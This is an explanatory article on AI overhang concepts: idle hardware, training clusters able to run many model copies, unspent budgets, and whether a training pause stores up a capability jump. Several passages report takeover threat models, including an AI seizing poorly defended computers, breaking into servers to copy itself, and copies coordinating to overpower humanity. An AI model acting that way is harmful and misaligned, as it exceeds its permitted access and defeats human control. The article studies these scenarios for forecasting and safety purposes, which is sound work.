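# Hardware Overhang, Compute Overhang and Capability Overhang in AI

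## Idle hardware waiting for software: the original idea

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), an overhang is a stock of something useful that cannot take effect yet because one other thing is missing. The stock may be computer chips, money, or abilities inside a finished AI model. Once the missing thing arrives, the stock can take effect quickly, and anyone who had watched only the results would see a jump. Judging a claimed overhang requires knowing what has accumulated, what is missing, and how fast the stock could then come into use. The speed is easy to neglect, but a warehouse of chips that needs two years of construction before anyone can switch it on cannot produce a sudden change, however large the stock.

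Authors have used "overhang" for at least four situations. In a *hardware overhang*, the oldest of these ideas, enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody first writes the software for them. In an *inference overhang*, the computers that a developer used to train a model can then run very many copies of it. In the debate over pausing AI, a *compute overhang* usually means computing power that builds up while a rule restricts training and that developers could use at once when the rule ends. A *capability overhang* is the set of abilities that a trained model already has, or could have with cheap additions, but that its users and testers have not yet drawn out.

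Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. It begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, and continues with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems and giving useful answers. Inference means running the finished network. Training a model takes orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more arithmetic than running it once. Algorithmic progress means reaching the same performance with less computing power, through better methods or data. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Writers call it "fast" or "hard" if it takes days to months, and "slow" or "soft" if years or longer.

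### From a remark to an argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the term "hardware overhang" in a December 2008 essay titled "Hard Takeoff", before Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made it widely known. The essay is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself and so becomes better at redesigning itself. More hardware could speed this up. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors whose next round of improvements would take fifty years. It then takes over badly defended computers across the internet, or rents a larger cloud. Ten thousand times more computing power might make it only ten times faster at improving itself, but every later improvement would also run on the larger base. Yudkowsky called this a "resource bonanza".

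The same essay uses "hardware overhang" for a different observation. Processors in 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, and nobody knew how to turn that speed into thinking. Anyone who found out how could move high-grade thought onto a computer's timescale in one step. Later authors often combine this overhang, which concerns machines that nobody yet knows how to use well, with the bonanza, which concerns machines that an AI does not yet control.

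*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from a forecast made by several AI researchers: computing power beyond that of the human brain will become cheap within a few decades, the software will probably follow within two more decades, and human-level AI will therefore arrive before 2060. Critics usually attacked the second step, because people could have fast machines and still not know how to program a mind. The paper works out what follows if the critics are right.

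Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, argued that an AI's effective intelligence rises with its hardware, because more hardware can make it faster or larger, or run more copies of it. The key factor is therefore how much spare hardware exists when the first human-level AI works.

If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers know roughly what to build and are waiting for a large enough machine. They succeed as soon as they can afford one, so the first human-level AI takes up nearly all of it and leaves little room for more copies. Takeoff comes early, and it is gradual because further growth depends on how quickly industry can supply more hardware.

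If software is the bottleneck, chips keep getting cheaper long after they could have run a human-level system, while researchers still lack the ideas to build one. Takeoff comes late, when researchers find those ideas, and it is sharp because one AI needs only a small part of the available hardware, so its makers can immediately run many copies, or a much faster or larger version.

Let *h* be the hardware that one human-level AI needs and *H* the hardware its makers can afford (this notation is not theirs). When they first succeed, they can run *H*/*h* copies. If hardware is the bottleneck, they succeed when *H* = *h* and can run one copy. If the software arrives *L* years later and *H* doubles every *d* years, they can run 2^(*L*/*d*) copies. A lag of twenty years with a doubling time of two years gives about a thousand copies.

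Sandberg thought there was considerable evidence for a software bottleneck. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Insights also seem to come one after another, so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten. Someone who doubts that AI software will arrive soon should therefore expect a more abrupt takeoff when it does, and Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth. Sandberg listed deliberately slowing Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, as one possible remedy, but questioned who would want that.

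Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, took up the term in 2011, when he spoke of a "massive hardware overhang" at an event held by a London-based transhumanist group (Wood 2011, *Future technology*). He added that the first AI would also find an internet's worth of computers to take over, which combines Yudkowsky's two ideas. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom 2014) uses "computing overhang" instead. It describes a scenario in which Moore's law continues while the algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult". When the software arrives, AIs can copy themselves across cheap hardware and soon outnumber people.

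*Hardware overhang*, a reference entry from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, adds the condition that somebody must be able to divert the hardware to running AI. Chips in telephones or in a bank's data centre therefore count only if their owners sell them, rent them out or lose control of them. The entry also describes the opposite case, in which the software comes before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful AI is very expensive and remains rare for that reason.

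### Recalcitrance, and the objection to it

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* the overhang becomes one term in a general model of takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, the notes and discussion of an online reading group that went through the book in 2014, gives the model as an equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. If recalcitrance falls to a tenth while effort stays the same, improvement is ten times faster. Bostrom expected effort to rise when the system was around human level, first because success would attract investment and later because the AI would do much of the work itself. He also gave reasons to think recalcitrance might be low at that point. A project could buy more hardware and grow by orders of magnitude. It could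 also draw on what the group's members called a "content overhang". People have already written down much of what they know, and an AI that reads quickly could absorb the internet in a short time. Bostrom concluded that a takeoff would likely last between minutes and years, but could last decades or more.

One member of the group objected that AI development would already have drawn on both stocks before reaching human level. An AI that can read at great speed would surely have read most of the internet earlier, while it was less capable and still learning to read. And if hardware is cheap, helpful, and able to partly replace good software, developers will have bought a lot of it well before human level. The overhang seems large only if one assumes that human-level AI will appear fully formed, with every easy source of improvement still unused.

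Another member replied that the ability to use the resources might arrive all at once. Systems below a certain level might be unable to read at all, or the right algorithm might differ so much from brute force that it does nothing until it is complete. Extra hardware would have been useless until then, so nobody would have bought it. The same member recognized that this answer attributes the jump to a discontinuity in the software, which itself needs explaining. A further suggestion, that a human-level AI could earn or steal resources its makers lacked, seemed to apply to a small project, such as nine men in a basement, but not to one with a government's budget.

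Developments since 2014 have mostly favoured the objection. The question of content is close to settled, because pretraining consists of reading, and models read the available text while they were still becoming more capable. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes how public training collections grew from about nine billion tokens (word fragments) in 2019, drawn from pages linked on Reddit, to scrapes of the whole internet by 2025.

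Leading AI developers also have no large stock of hardware that AI cannot use, because they now buy all the chips they can get and current methods turn extra chips into better models. They also have a lasting reason to keep such a surplus from forming. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) treats researchers and computing power as complements, since researchers need computers to test their ideas and extra computers are of little use without ideas worth testing. When AI makes a company's researchers more productive, the company therefore has a strong incentive to expand its research computing in proportion.

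A weaker form of the missing-insight reply is still plausible. The chips are busy, but current methods may waste most of their capacity, and a better method might get far more out of them. Patel and Han offer some support for this. They argue that research on model design contributed mainly by making larger amounts of computing usable at all, since training runs tend to break in new ways as they grow. The gradients that steer learning explode or vanish, or memory runs out. Each fix made it possible to use hardware that had been of little use for a single large run. But the fixes came over years, one constraint at a time, and using spare capacity gradually leads to a much gentler takeoff than the one Shulman and Sandberg described.

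### Old computers, new chess programs

At least in narrow fields, one can measure how much more performance better software gets from the same machine. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) did this for chess. In 1997 the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips running algorithms that are simple by current standards. Hippke took a much later program, Stockfish 8, and imitated a slower computer by limiting how many positions it could search per game. Hippke then measured the program's strength at each speed through ten thousand simulated games against slowed copies of itself and against older programs, and used old benchmarks to match each speed to a year.

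Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level, an Elo chess rating of about 2,850, at 68 million instructions per second. An ordinary Intel 486 processor from 1994 manages about 70 million, so with the right program, a desktop computer could have beaten the champion three years before the supercomputer did. Hippke put the gap at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude in computing power. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, restated the result for a typical 1997 home computer, on which the program would have scored around 3,000.

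This is good evidence that hardware can be capable of more than existing software gets out of it, but weaker evidence for a sudden jump in capability. The experiment compares the two ends of a long period of chess programming, and the gains in between came from a succession of programs, so the thousandfold improvement did not arrive all at once. The experiment also doesn't show whether programmers in 1994 could have written Stockfish with only 1994 machines to test it on. The gap between old and new programs narrows on very slow computers, where no algorithm can do much. Hippke also found that chess programs built on neural networks perform worse on old hardware, and some would not fit in its memory.

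Neural networks are what matters for AI now, and their software has improved faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for large language models, which imply that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. At that pace a saving of two to three orders of magnitude takes roughly three to seven years. (These figures concern the cost of training a model, whereas Hippke measured the cost of running a program.)

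Such a saving does not necessarily apply to every available computer. Patel and Han trained small models with each year's published methods and data, using at most 10^19 arithmetic operations. They found that between 2019 and 2025 better data made training 12 times more efficient and better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold, far less than a halving every eight months would give over six years. Scale may account for part of the difference. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times more efficient at 10^25. If that pattern is general, new software helps the big clusters that developers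 already keep busy more than it helps the scattered ordinary machines in Yudkowsky's and Tallinn's scenarios.

### A sudden bend in OpenAI's loss curve

A more recent measurement appears at first to show an overhang coming into use. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. For a text of *N* tokens, it is −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual *i*th token.

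In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026. After a break in the trend in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

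In the chess experiment, Hippke held the program fixed and varied the computer, whereas OpenAI's models differ in methods, data and computing power all at once. The bend therefore doesn't show how much more the company now gets from a given chip. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the curve also leaves out everything after pretraining. The omission is large. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

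The bend itself is also in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. A Swedish news item, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports that two broader indexes of capability, ECI and MCI, have stayed on trend. METR's tentative explanation for this gap is that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens.

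If the bend is real, one proposed cause fits the original idea fairly well. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used up a "compute overhang" in a few rapid scale-ups over five or six months. On this account, chips had accumulated while working pretraining methods were missing. The chips need not have been idle in the meantime. Mowshowitz reads the same curve as a sign that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training, which also use computing power. gw presents the account as the hypothesis to beat, not as proven. Testing it would require knowing how much computing power went into each of the 13 models, which cannot be read from a loss curve.

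## Computing power for many copies of a trained model

Training a neural network takes a far larger machine than running it, so a company that can afford the training run finishes with enough computers to run a large population of copies, even if no chip in the world was idle beforehand. In Sandberg's gentler scenario, by contrast, researchers wait for a large enough machine, and the first human-level AI takes up nearly all of it. In this inference overhang, the stock is the training cluster and the missing piece is the finished model. Once the model is finished, the stock can be used after only a short delay, since the same machines can load the model and start generating text.

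An early version of the idea appears in the comments under Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), a LessWrong post about a different overhang. One commenter described a "neural net overhang", in which creating a powerful network costs millions of times more than running it. Another found this reassuring, because an AI that is so expensive to train could not quickly retrain itself into something better. The first replied that it would not need to, because once its developer had paid to train it, they could run thousands of copies, adapt the model cheaply to related tasks, or train a much smaller model to imitate it.

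### How many copies?

A standard approximation gives the size of this population. Suppose a model has *N* parameters (its adjustable numbers) and trains on *D* tokens. To process one token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2*N* operations. Training also has to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about 4*N* more, so the whole run needs about 6*ND* operations. With the same amount of arithmetic, the machines could generate

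6*ND* / 2*N* = 3*D* tokens.

If a cluster trained a model on *D* tokens in *T* seconds, and each copy writes *r* tokens a second, the cluster can run 3*D*/(*Tr*) copies at the same time. This number doesn't depend on the model's size, because the computation needed for each token is proportional to size in both training and use.

Suppose a hypothetical model is trained on *D* = 15 trillion tokens over 100 days. The same machines could then generate 45 trillion tokens in another 100 days, or about 5.2 million a second. That is enough to run roughly 100,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. Finishing the same training in 50 days would require twice as many machines, which could then run twice as many copies.

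Real clusters usually fall short of this, mainly because of memory. The research group Epoch AI analyzed the problem for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). A chip can read many tokens of a prompt at once, but it writes a response one token at a time and has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each token, about 500 gigabytes in this case. Much of its capacity for arithmetic goes unused during the fetch. Serving hundreds of users together lets them share each fetch, but the chip must also fetch stored results for everything already in each user's conversation, which adds up to a lot of data when conversations are long.

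Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request included 8,000 tokens of input. The figure falls to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input, about the average for coding agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), and to 500 million with 128,000. The same proportional drops would cut the 100,000 copies to 30,000 and 2,500.

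Kimi K2.6 is sparse, so it uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. Sparsity reduces the computation needed for training and for generating text in the same proportion, so the figure of 3*D* still holds, but the chips must keep the whole model in memory. Long hidden reasoning doesn't change the number of copies, but each copy takes longer to answer. At 50 tokens a second, a copy that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before every answer needs more than three minutes per answer. Reinforcement learning raises the estimate because it adds operations to the 6*ND* for pretraining, so the developer needs a larger cluster.

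Developers also need these chips to serve customers and train new models. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing around tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold, and noted that Anthropic had cut its customers' quotas at peak hours. A developer that uses its cluster to run copies for itself therefore loses revenue or delays its next model. The chips still count as an overhang because a single owner can quickly decide to redirect them.

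### Karnofsky's several hundred million

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a calculation of this kind in a well-known argument. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) argued that even AIs with merely human abilities could overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. Earlier writers had mostly feared an AI far more intelligent than people.

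Karnofsky's figures come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates what it would take to train and run an AI able to transform the economy. He assumed that such a system arrives around 2036, takes 10^30 operations to train, and needs 10^14 operations a second to run. The operations used in training would be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, more than a thousand times the staff of Google and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware.

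Karnofsky also considered a world where human-level AI is restricted to a tiny share of computers. A single AI that broke into enough servers could still copy itself across them, which Carl Shulman describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". This scenario combines the older hardware overhang with the inference overhang, because the copies would run on other people's machines.

The estimate depends heavily on the size of the training run. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 operations, one two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. If each copy needed the same computing power as in his estimate, that would be enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year. A smaller number may not weaken the wider argument. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a critique by a self-described non-specialist, accepts a takeover as plausible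 but doubts that it would require so many copies.

### What if each copy has to think for a long time?

Karnofsky's calculation also assumes that a human-level model is cheap to run. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that scores higher when it uses more computing power to reason before it answers. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a January 2025 forum post, raised the question of what would happen to Karnofsky's "deployment overhang" if the first human-level systems were as expensive to run as o1's successor, o3.

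Toby Ord gave a fuller answer a month later in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If developers get the best performance by using a hundred times as much inference compute on each task, the cluster can run only 1% as many tasks at once. In the illustrative calculation, the number of copies falls from 100,000 to 1,000. The first human-level systems might even cost more than the human workers they match, in which case their earnings could not pay for more copies. Researchers would have some time to study such a system and show it to political leaders before it changed society.

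Ord suggests a rule of thumb that ten times more inference improves a model about as much as five (10^0.7) times more pretraining. A hundredfold increase in inference is then worth about 25 times more training. Developers who choose the larger training run usually split the increase evenly between parameters and data, so the training data, *D*, grows fivefold. If the run still takes 100 days, the larger cluster it requires can run 500,000 copies. Two equally able models could thus start with 1,000 copies if the improvement came from inference and 500,000 if it came from training.

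Developers can also do the long reasoning during training. They let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the resulting answers directly, and repeat the process. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, learned the board game Go this way. Ord reports that the final program had an estimated rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves, far above any human player, and 3,055 without any search, about the level of a human professional. A language model that improved this way would again need little computing power per copy, so developers could run many copies, though Ord thought it unclear whether the method would work for language models.

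Ord later argued, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, that heavier inference accounted for most recent progress. The bend in OpenAI's loss curve in February 2026, if it is real, suggests that pretraining has since begun to contribute more. According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a hundredfold shortage of copies would last between eight months and two years. Ord's argument is therefore a good reason to expect fewer copies at first, but a weak reason to expect the number to stay small.

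### Whether the copies add up

A large population of AIs matters most if it speeds up further progress. *Counting AGIs* (2024), a forum post, compares a hundred million AIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, to a doubling of the US workforce. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, argued that hundreds of millions of human-level AIs could automate AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress, a gain of at least five orders of magnitude, into one year.

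The main objection is that some steps have to wait for others. Sandberg's doubt that extra researchers can make up for a shortage of time applies to copies too. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, *n* copies can speed up a project by a factor of at most 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the share of the work that must happen in sequence. If that share is a tenth, even a million copies speed up the project less than tenfold.

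If AIs think faster than people, sequential thinking would also take less time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects millions of instances working at 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that they may be limited by how quickly the physical world or other software responds. AI research is limited in this way by its experiments, which run on the same chips as the copies, so a chip that runs another AI researcher is unavailable for testing that researcher's ideas. Shulman pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023 that a developer can also use its computing power to train larger AIs, which may help more than running more instances of the existing one.

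Some work, such as the search for a mathematical proof, is easier to divide among many copies. The search needs few experiments, the copies can try different routes at the same time, and a computer can often check the result. Ord expects extra inference to help most where a solution can be objectively verified, as in some mathematics and programming. Even in these fields, a step that builds on an earlier result has to wait for that result.

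Epoch AI's Jason Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the capacity to run large populations of agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of the difference comes from newer chips, which have improved more at running models than at raw arithmetic. By mid-2026, each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

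Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, projected how many agents new hardware could run, based on expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production. Hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable current models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. The upper end of the first range is close to Karnofsky's figure, but it covers the whole industry's chips, whereas Karnofsky imagined one developer with a single training cluster.

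### Unspent money: Jones's overhang

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had shown that a much larger version of a known design could do much more. In the post that prompted the "neural net overhang" comment, Jones thought that companies could already pay for versions orders of magnitude larger and had held back only because they had not realised what these would do. Jones expected that, after seeing GPT-3's results, Google, Facebook and similar companies would start projects a hundred times its size in a matter of months. Governments could spend even more. Jones noted that the Apollo programme took a share of the American economy that would be worth about $1 trillion in 2020.

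In this case, money was available to train a larger model, but the conviction to spend it was missing. An inference overhang, by contrast, consists of chips that a company already has, which run copies of an existing model.

Nine months later, nobody had announced a project near a hundred times the size of GPT-3, and Jones called the post "shrill". Jones had reacted unusually strongly to GPT-3 and assumed the reaction was typical. The unspent budgets still seemed real, but the people who controlled them were much harder to persuade than Jones had expected. A commenter also pointed out that connecting 500,000 chips for one training run is a very different engineering problem from connecting 500.

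Companies did spend the money, but over several years. GPT-3 took about 3.14×10^23 operations to train, and Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as many. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a rate at which a hundredfold increase takes nearly three years. Jones was therefore right that there was room for far larger models but wrong about how soon they would come. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Companies no longer lack the conviction to spend, but the supply of memory chips now limits how fast they can turn money into computing power.

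## Does a pause store up a dangerous jump?

In a compute overhang, the stock is computing power and the missing piece is permission to train larger models with it. Opponents of a pause on AI development argue that the overhang it left behind could make AI more dangerous. Written out in full, their argument has six premises:

1. Chips, algorithms and budgets keep improving during the pause.
2. The pause restricts training but not these inputs.
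3. The pause ends abruptly.
4. Developers can then quickly use what has built up.
5. The resulting jump in capability is more dangerous than the same progress in small steps.
6. This extra danger outweighs whatever the pause gained.

The first four premises predict a jump. A case against pausing also needs the last two.

### Altman, Bostrom and the 2023 debate

In February 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a version of the argument to support building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, sooner. In OpenAI's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that shorter timelines would probably lead to a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem and adapt. But the essay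 also favours slowing down at critical junctures, and suggests that leading developers may at some point need to limit the growth of computing power used to create new models. Such a limit would hold back training while chips kept improving, which is how a compute overhang forms.

OpenAI then set out to acquire far more computing power. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, argued that this contradicted the essay. A later LessWrong comment by the article's author put OpenAI's 2025 computing deals at up to $1.5 trillion. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same charge in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They call the overhang argument Altman's excuse for rushing ahead, and say the chip-building showed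 it was hollow. The charge is a good reason to doubt that the argument guided OpenAI's decisions, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Opponents of a pause developed the argument in an online debate later in 2023. They noted that most proposals, including a well-known open letter, would stop the training of larger models but not research on better hardware. The computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one, and if the pause ended suddenly, developers would get the whole gain at once. Existing models would also improve during the pause, because cheaper computing lets a model try many answers and check its own work.

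In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom lists the overhang as one of fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If progress after the pause were explosive, the world would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems. In a more extreme version, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, and nobody can govern them any more. Even so, under many of the paper's assumptions, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. The paper considers only the interests of people alive today, many of whom superintelligence might save from disease and ageing.

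### How large would the jump be?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the computing power usable for training grew at the same rate throughout a two-year pause, the first training run afterwards could be about 6 times (2.5²) as large as the last one before the pause. If better algorithms also kept halving the training compute needed for a given performance every six to eight months, that requirement would fall by a factor of 8 to 16 in two years. Together, these gains would make the first run equivalent to one using 50 to 100 times the compute of the last run before the pause.

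The size of the jump depends heavily on the assumed growth rates. In one calculation from the pause debate, chips and algorithms each improve fourfold a year and budgets double every year. The first training run after a three-year pause would then use about 32,000 times as much effective compute as the last run before it.

In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman compared two simple models of AI progress after a pause. In the first, progress returns to where it would have been without the pause as soon as developers may train again. In the second, developers resume at the old rate from where they stopped, so a two-year pause delays all later progress by two years. Stein-Perlman thought the truth was somewhere in between.

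Let *f* be the share of the missed progress that developers recover at once (this notation is not Stein-Perlman's). A pause of *T* years then leads to a jump worth *fT* years of progress and a lasting delay of (1 − *f*)*T* years. For a given *T*, a larger jump means a shorter delay, so the more weight someone gives to the objection that a pause would cause a violent jump, the less they can give to the objection that it would hold back the benefits of AI for years afterwards.

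Suppose training compute had been growing fivefold a year, its recent rate, before the pause. Two more years of that growth would have brought a 25-fold increase. A sixfold increase equals about 14 months of growth at that rate, so measured by computing power alone, *f* is a little under 0.6 and the lasting delay is about 10 months.

### Would the chips and the money keep coming?

Jeffrey Heninger points out in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) that AI companies are a large part of the reason AI chips improve and multiply. AI is one of the major markets for graphics processors and the only market for TPUs, a type of chip designed for AI. A ban would also signal to investors that AI would not be the next big thing. Venture capital can leave quickly, and researchers would leave more slowly but take longer to win back.

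This could shrink the overhang considerably. In the 2023 debate, the figure of a doubling every 2.5 years referred to computing power per dollar. At that rate, a training run with an unchanged budget would be only 1.7 times larger after two years, although chips designed for AI may improve faster than the older graphics chips behind the figure. Much of the 2.5-fold annual growth in Epoch AI's estimate comes from companies buying more chips, which they would have less reason to do if they could not train larger models.

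Opponents of a pause reply that companies would still need chips to run their existing models. This reply is stronger now than it was in 2023 because demand for tokens is already outgrowing the capacity to produce them, so chip factories would probably stay busy under a ban on training alone. But the chips would also be in use, so a developer would have to take them away from paying customers to start a giant training run on the day the ban ended.

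Investors' response is harder to predict. After a stock market crash in November 2026 wiped out about $3 trillion, some commentators blamed the AI regulation they expected from a Democratic Congress. MacCarthy and Klaus reject this explanation in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (2026). They argue that AI shares had fallen before the election because investors had realised that revenue would probably not match spending. In October the research firm Gartner had forecast $7 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure through 2030 but only $3.6 trillion of related revenue. If MacCarthy and Klaus are right, the crash is poor evidence that regulation drives investors away, but it shows that investment could fall sharply even without a pause.

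The second premise fits only some proposals. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted an international agreement that would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. If such a ban worked, much less computing power and algorithmic progress would build up during the pause.

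A broad pause would also be much harder to enforce. Graphics chips have many other uses, and any country that stayed out, or joined and cheated, could gain a large economic and military advantage. Some opponents in the 2023 debate feared that a body powerful enough to enforce a global ban could become a permanent tyranny. These objections are serious, but they are unrelated to overhang. The overhang argument applies mainly to narrow pauses, which are easier to introduce.

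### When other technologies stopped

Heninger looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies, and found none. A precedent would have shown a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the trend because some important input had kept improving.

The land speed record came closest to showing a jump after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Engines improved during the pause because the war produced the jet engine, but jet engines became widely available to private buyers only after 1958. Once a jet-powered car took the record, speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they did not quite reach the old trend before progress paused again.

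Optical cables fit the expected curve better, but progress stalled because the next generation of cable needed three design changes at once, not because an outside event had held it back. Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, ended completely. Industry made great advances during those years, yet Americans drank less afterwards than before the ban, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Heninger could not find usable price data. A follow-up on LessWrong considered the US navy between the world wars, where something similar may have happened, but the navies of the other great powers showed no such pattern.

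This evidence should lower confidence in a jump, but not by much. Few technologies depend on a single input as heavily as AI depends on computing power, and fewer still have had a pause imposed from outside, so the several hundred graphs contain only a handful of real tests. The land speed record also differs from AI because racing cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so a halt in record attempts could not slow engine development, whereas a halt in AI training could slow the development of AI chips.

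Heninger also argues that the coalition that wins a temporary ban usually still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry opposing it has become poorer and less influential. When a ban does end, some of its restrictions tend to survive. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA. Strict guidelines replaced the halt the next year, and the rules are still tighter than they were before it.

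A sudden end is still possible. Stein-Perlman notes that the rule might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after an alarming advance abroad. Companies might also find a way around it. Stein-Perlman therefore suggests raising the ceiling on training gradually. Opponents of a pause correctly answer that the computing power allowed for training would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. Suppose that usable computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and a government phases out a two-year pause over two years. The computing power used for training would then grow about sixfold a year until it caught up, but developers and regulators would see this growth coming and could stop it partway.

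Developers might also struggle to use the accumulated computing power quickly. Stein-Perlman argues that a training run of 10^28 operations would go better for a company that had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier, and that some algorithmic improvements only become possible or useful at larger scales. A developer that stops scaling also loses some of the revenue, user data and talent that new models bring. Large runs tend to break in new ways as they grow, as Patel and Han found, and a company cannot fix problems it has not yet encountered. A full and immediate return to the earlier trend therefore seems unlikely, even if every chip is available.

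### Small steps and large ones

Opponents of a pause fear that a jump would make alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, harder. If progress comes in small steps, researchers can study each model, correct what goes wrong and use models they already trust to help check the next one. After a jump, they would face a far more capable system without having worked with the models in between.

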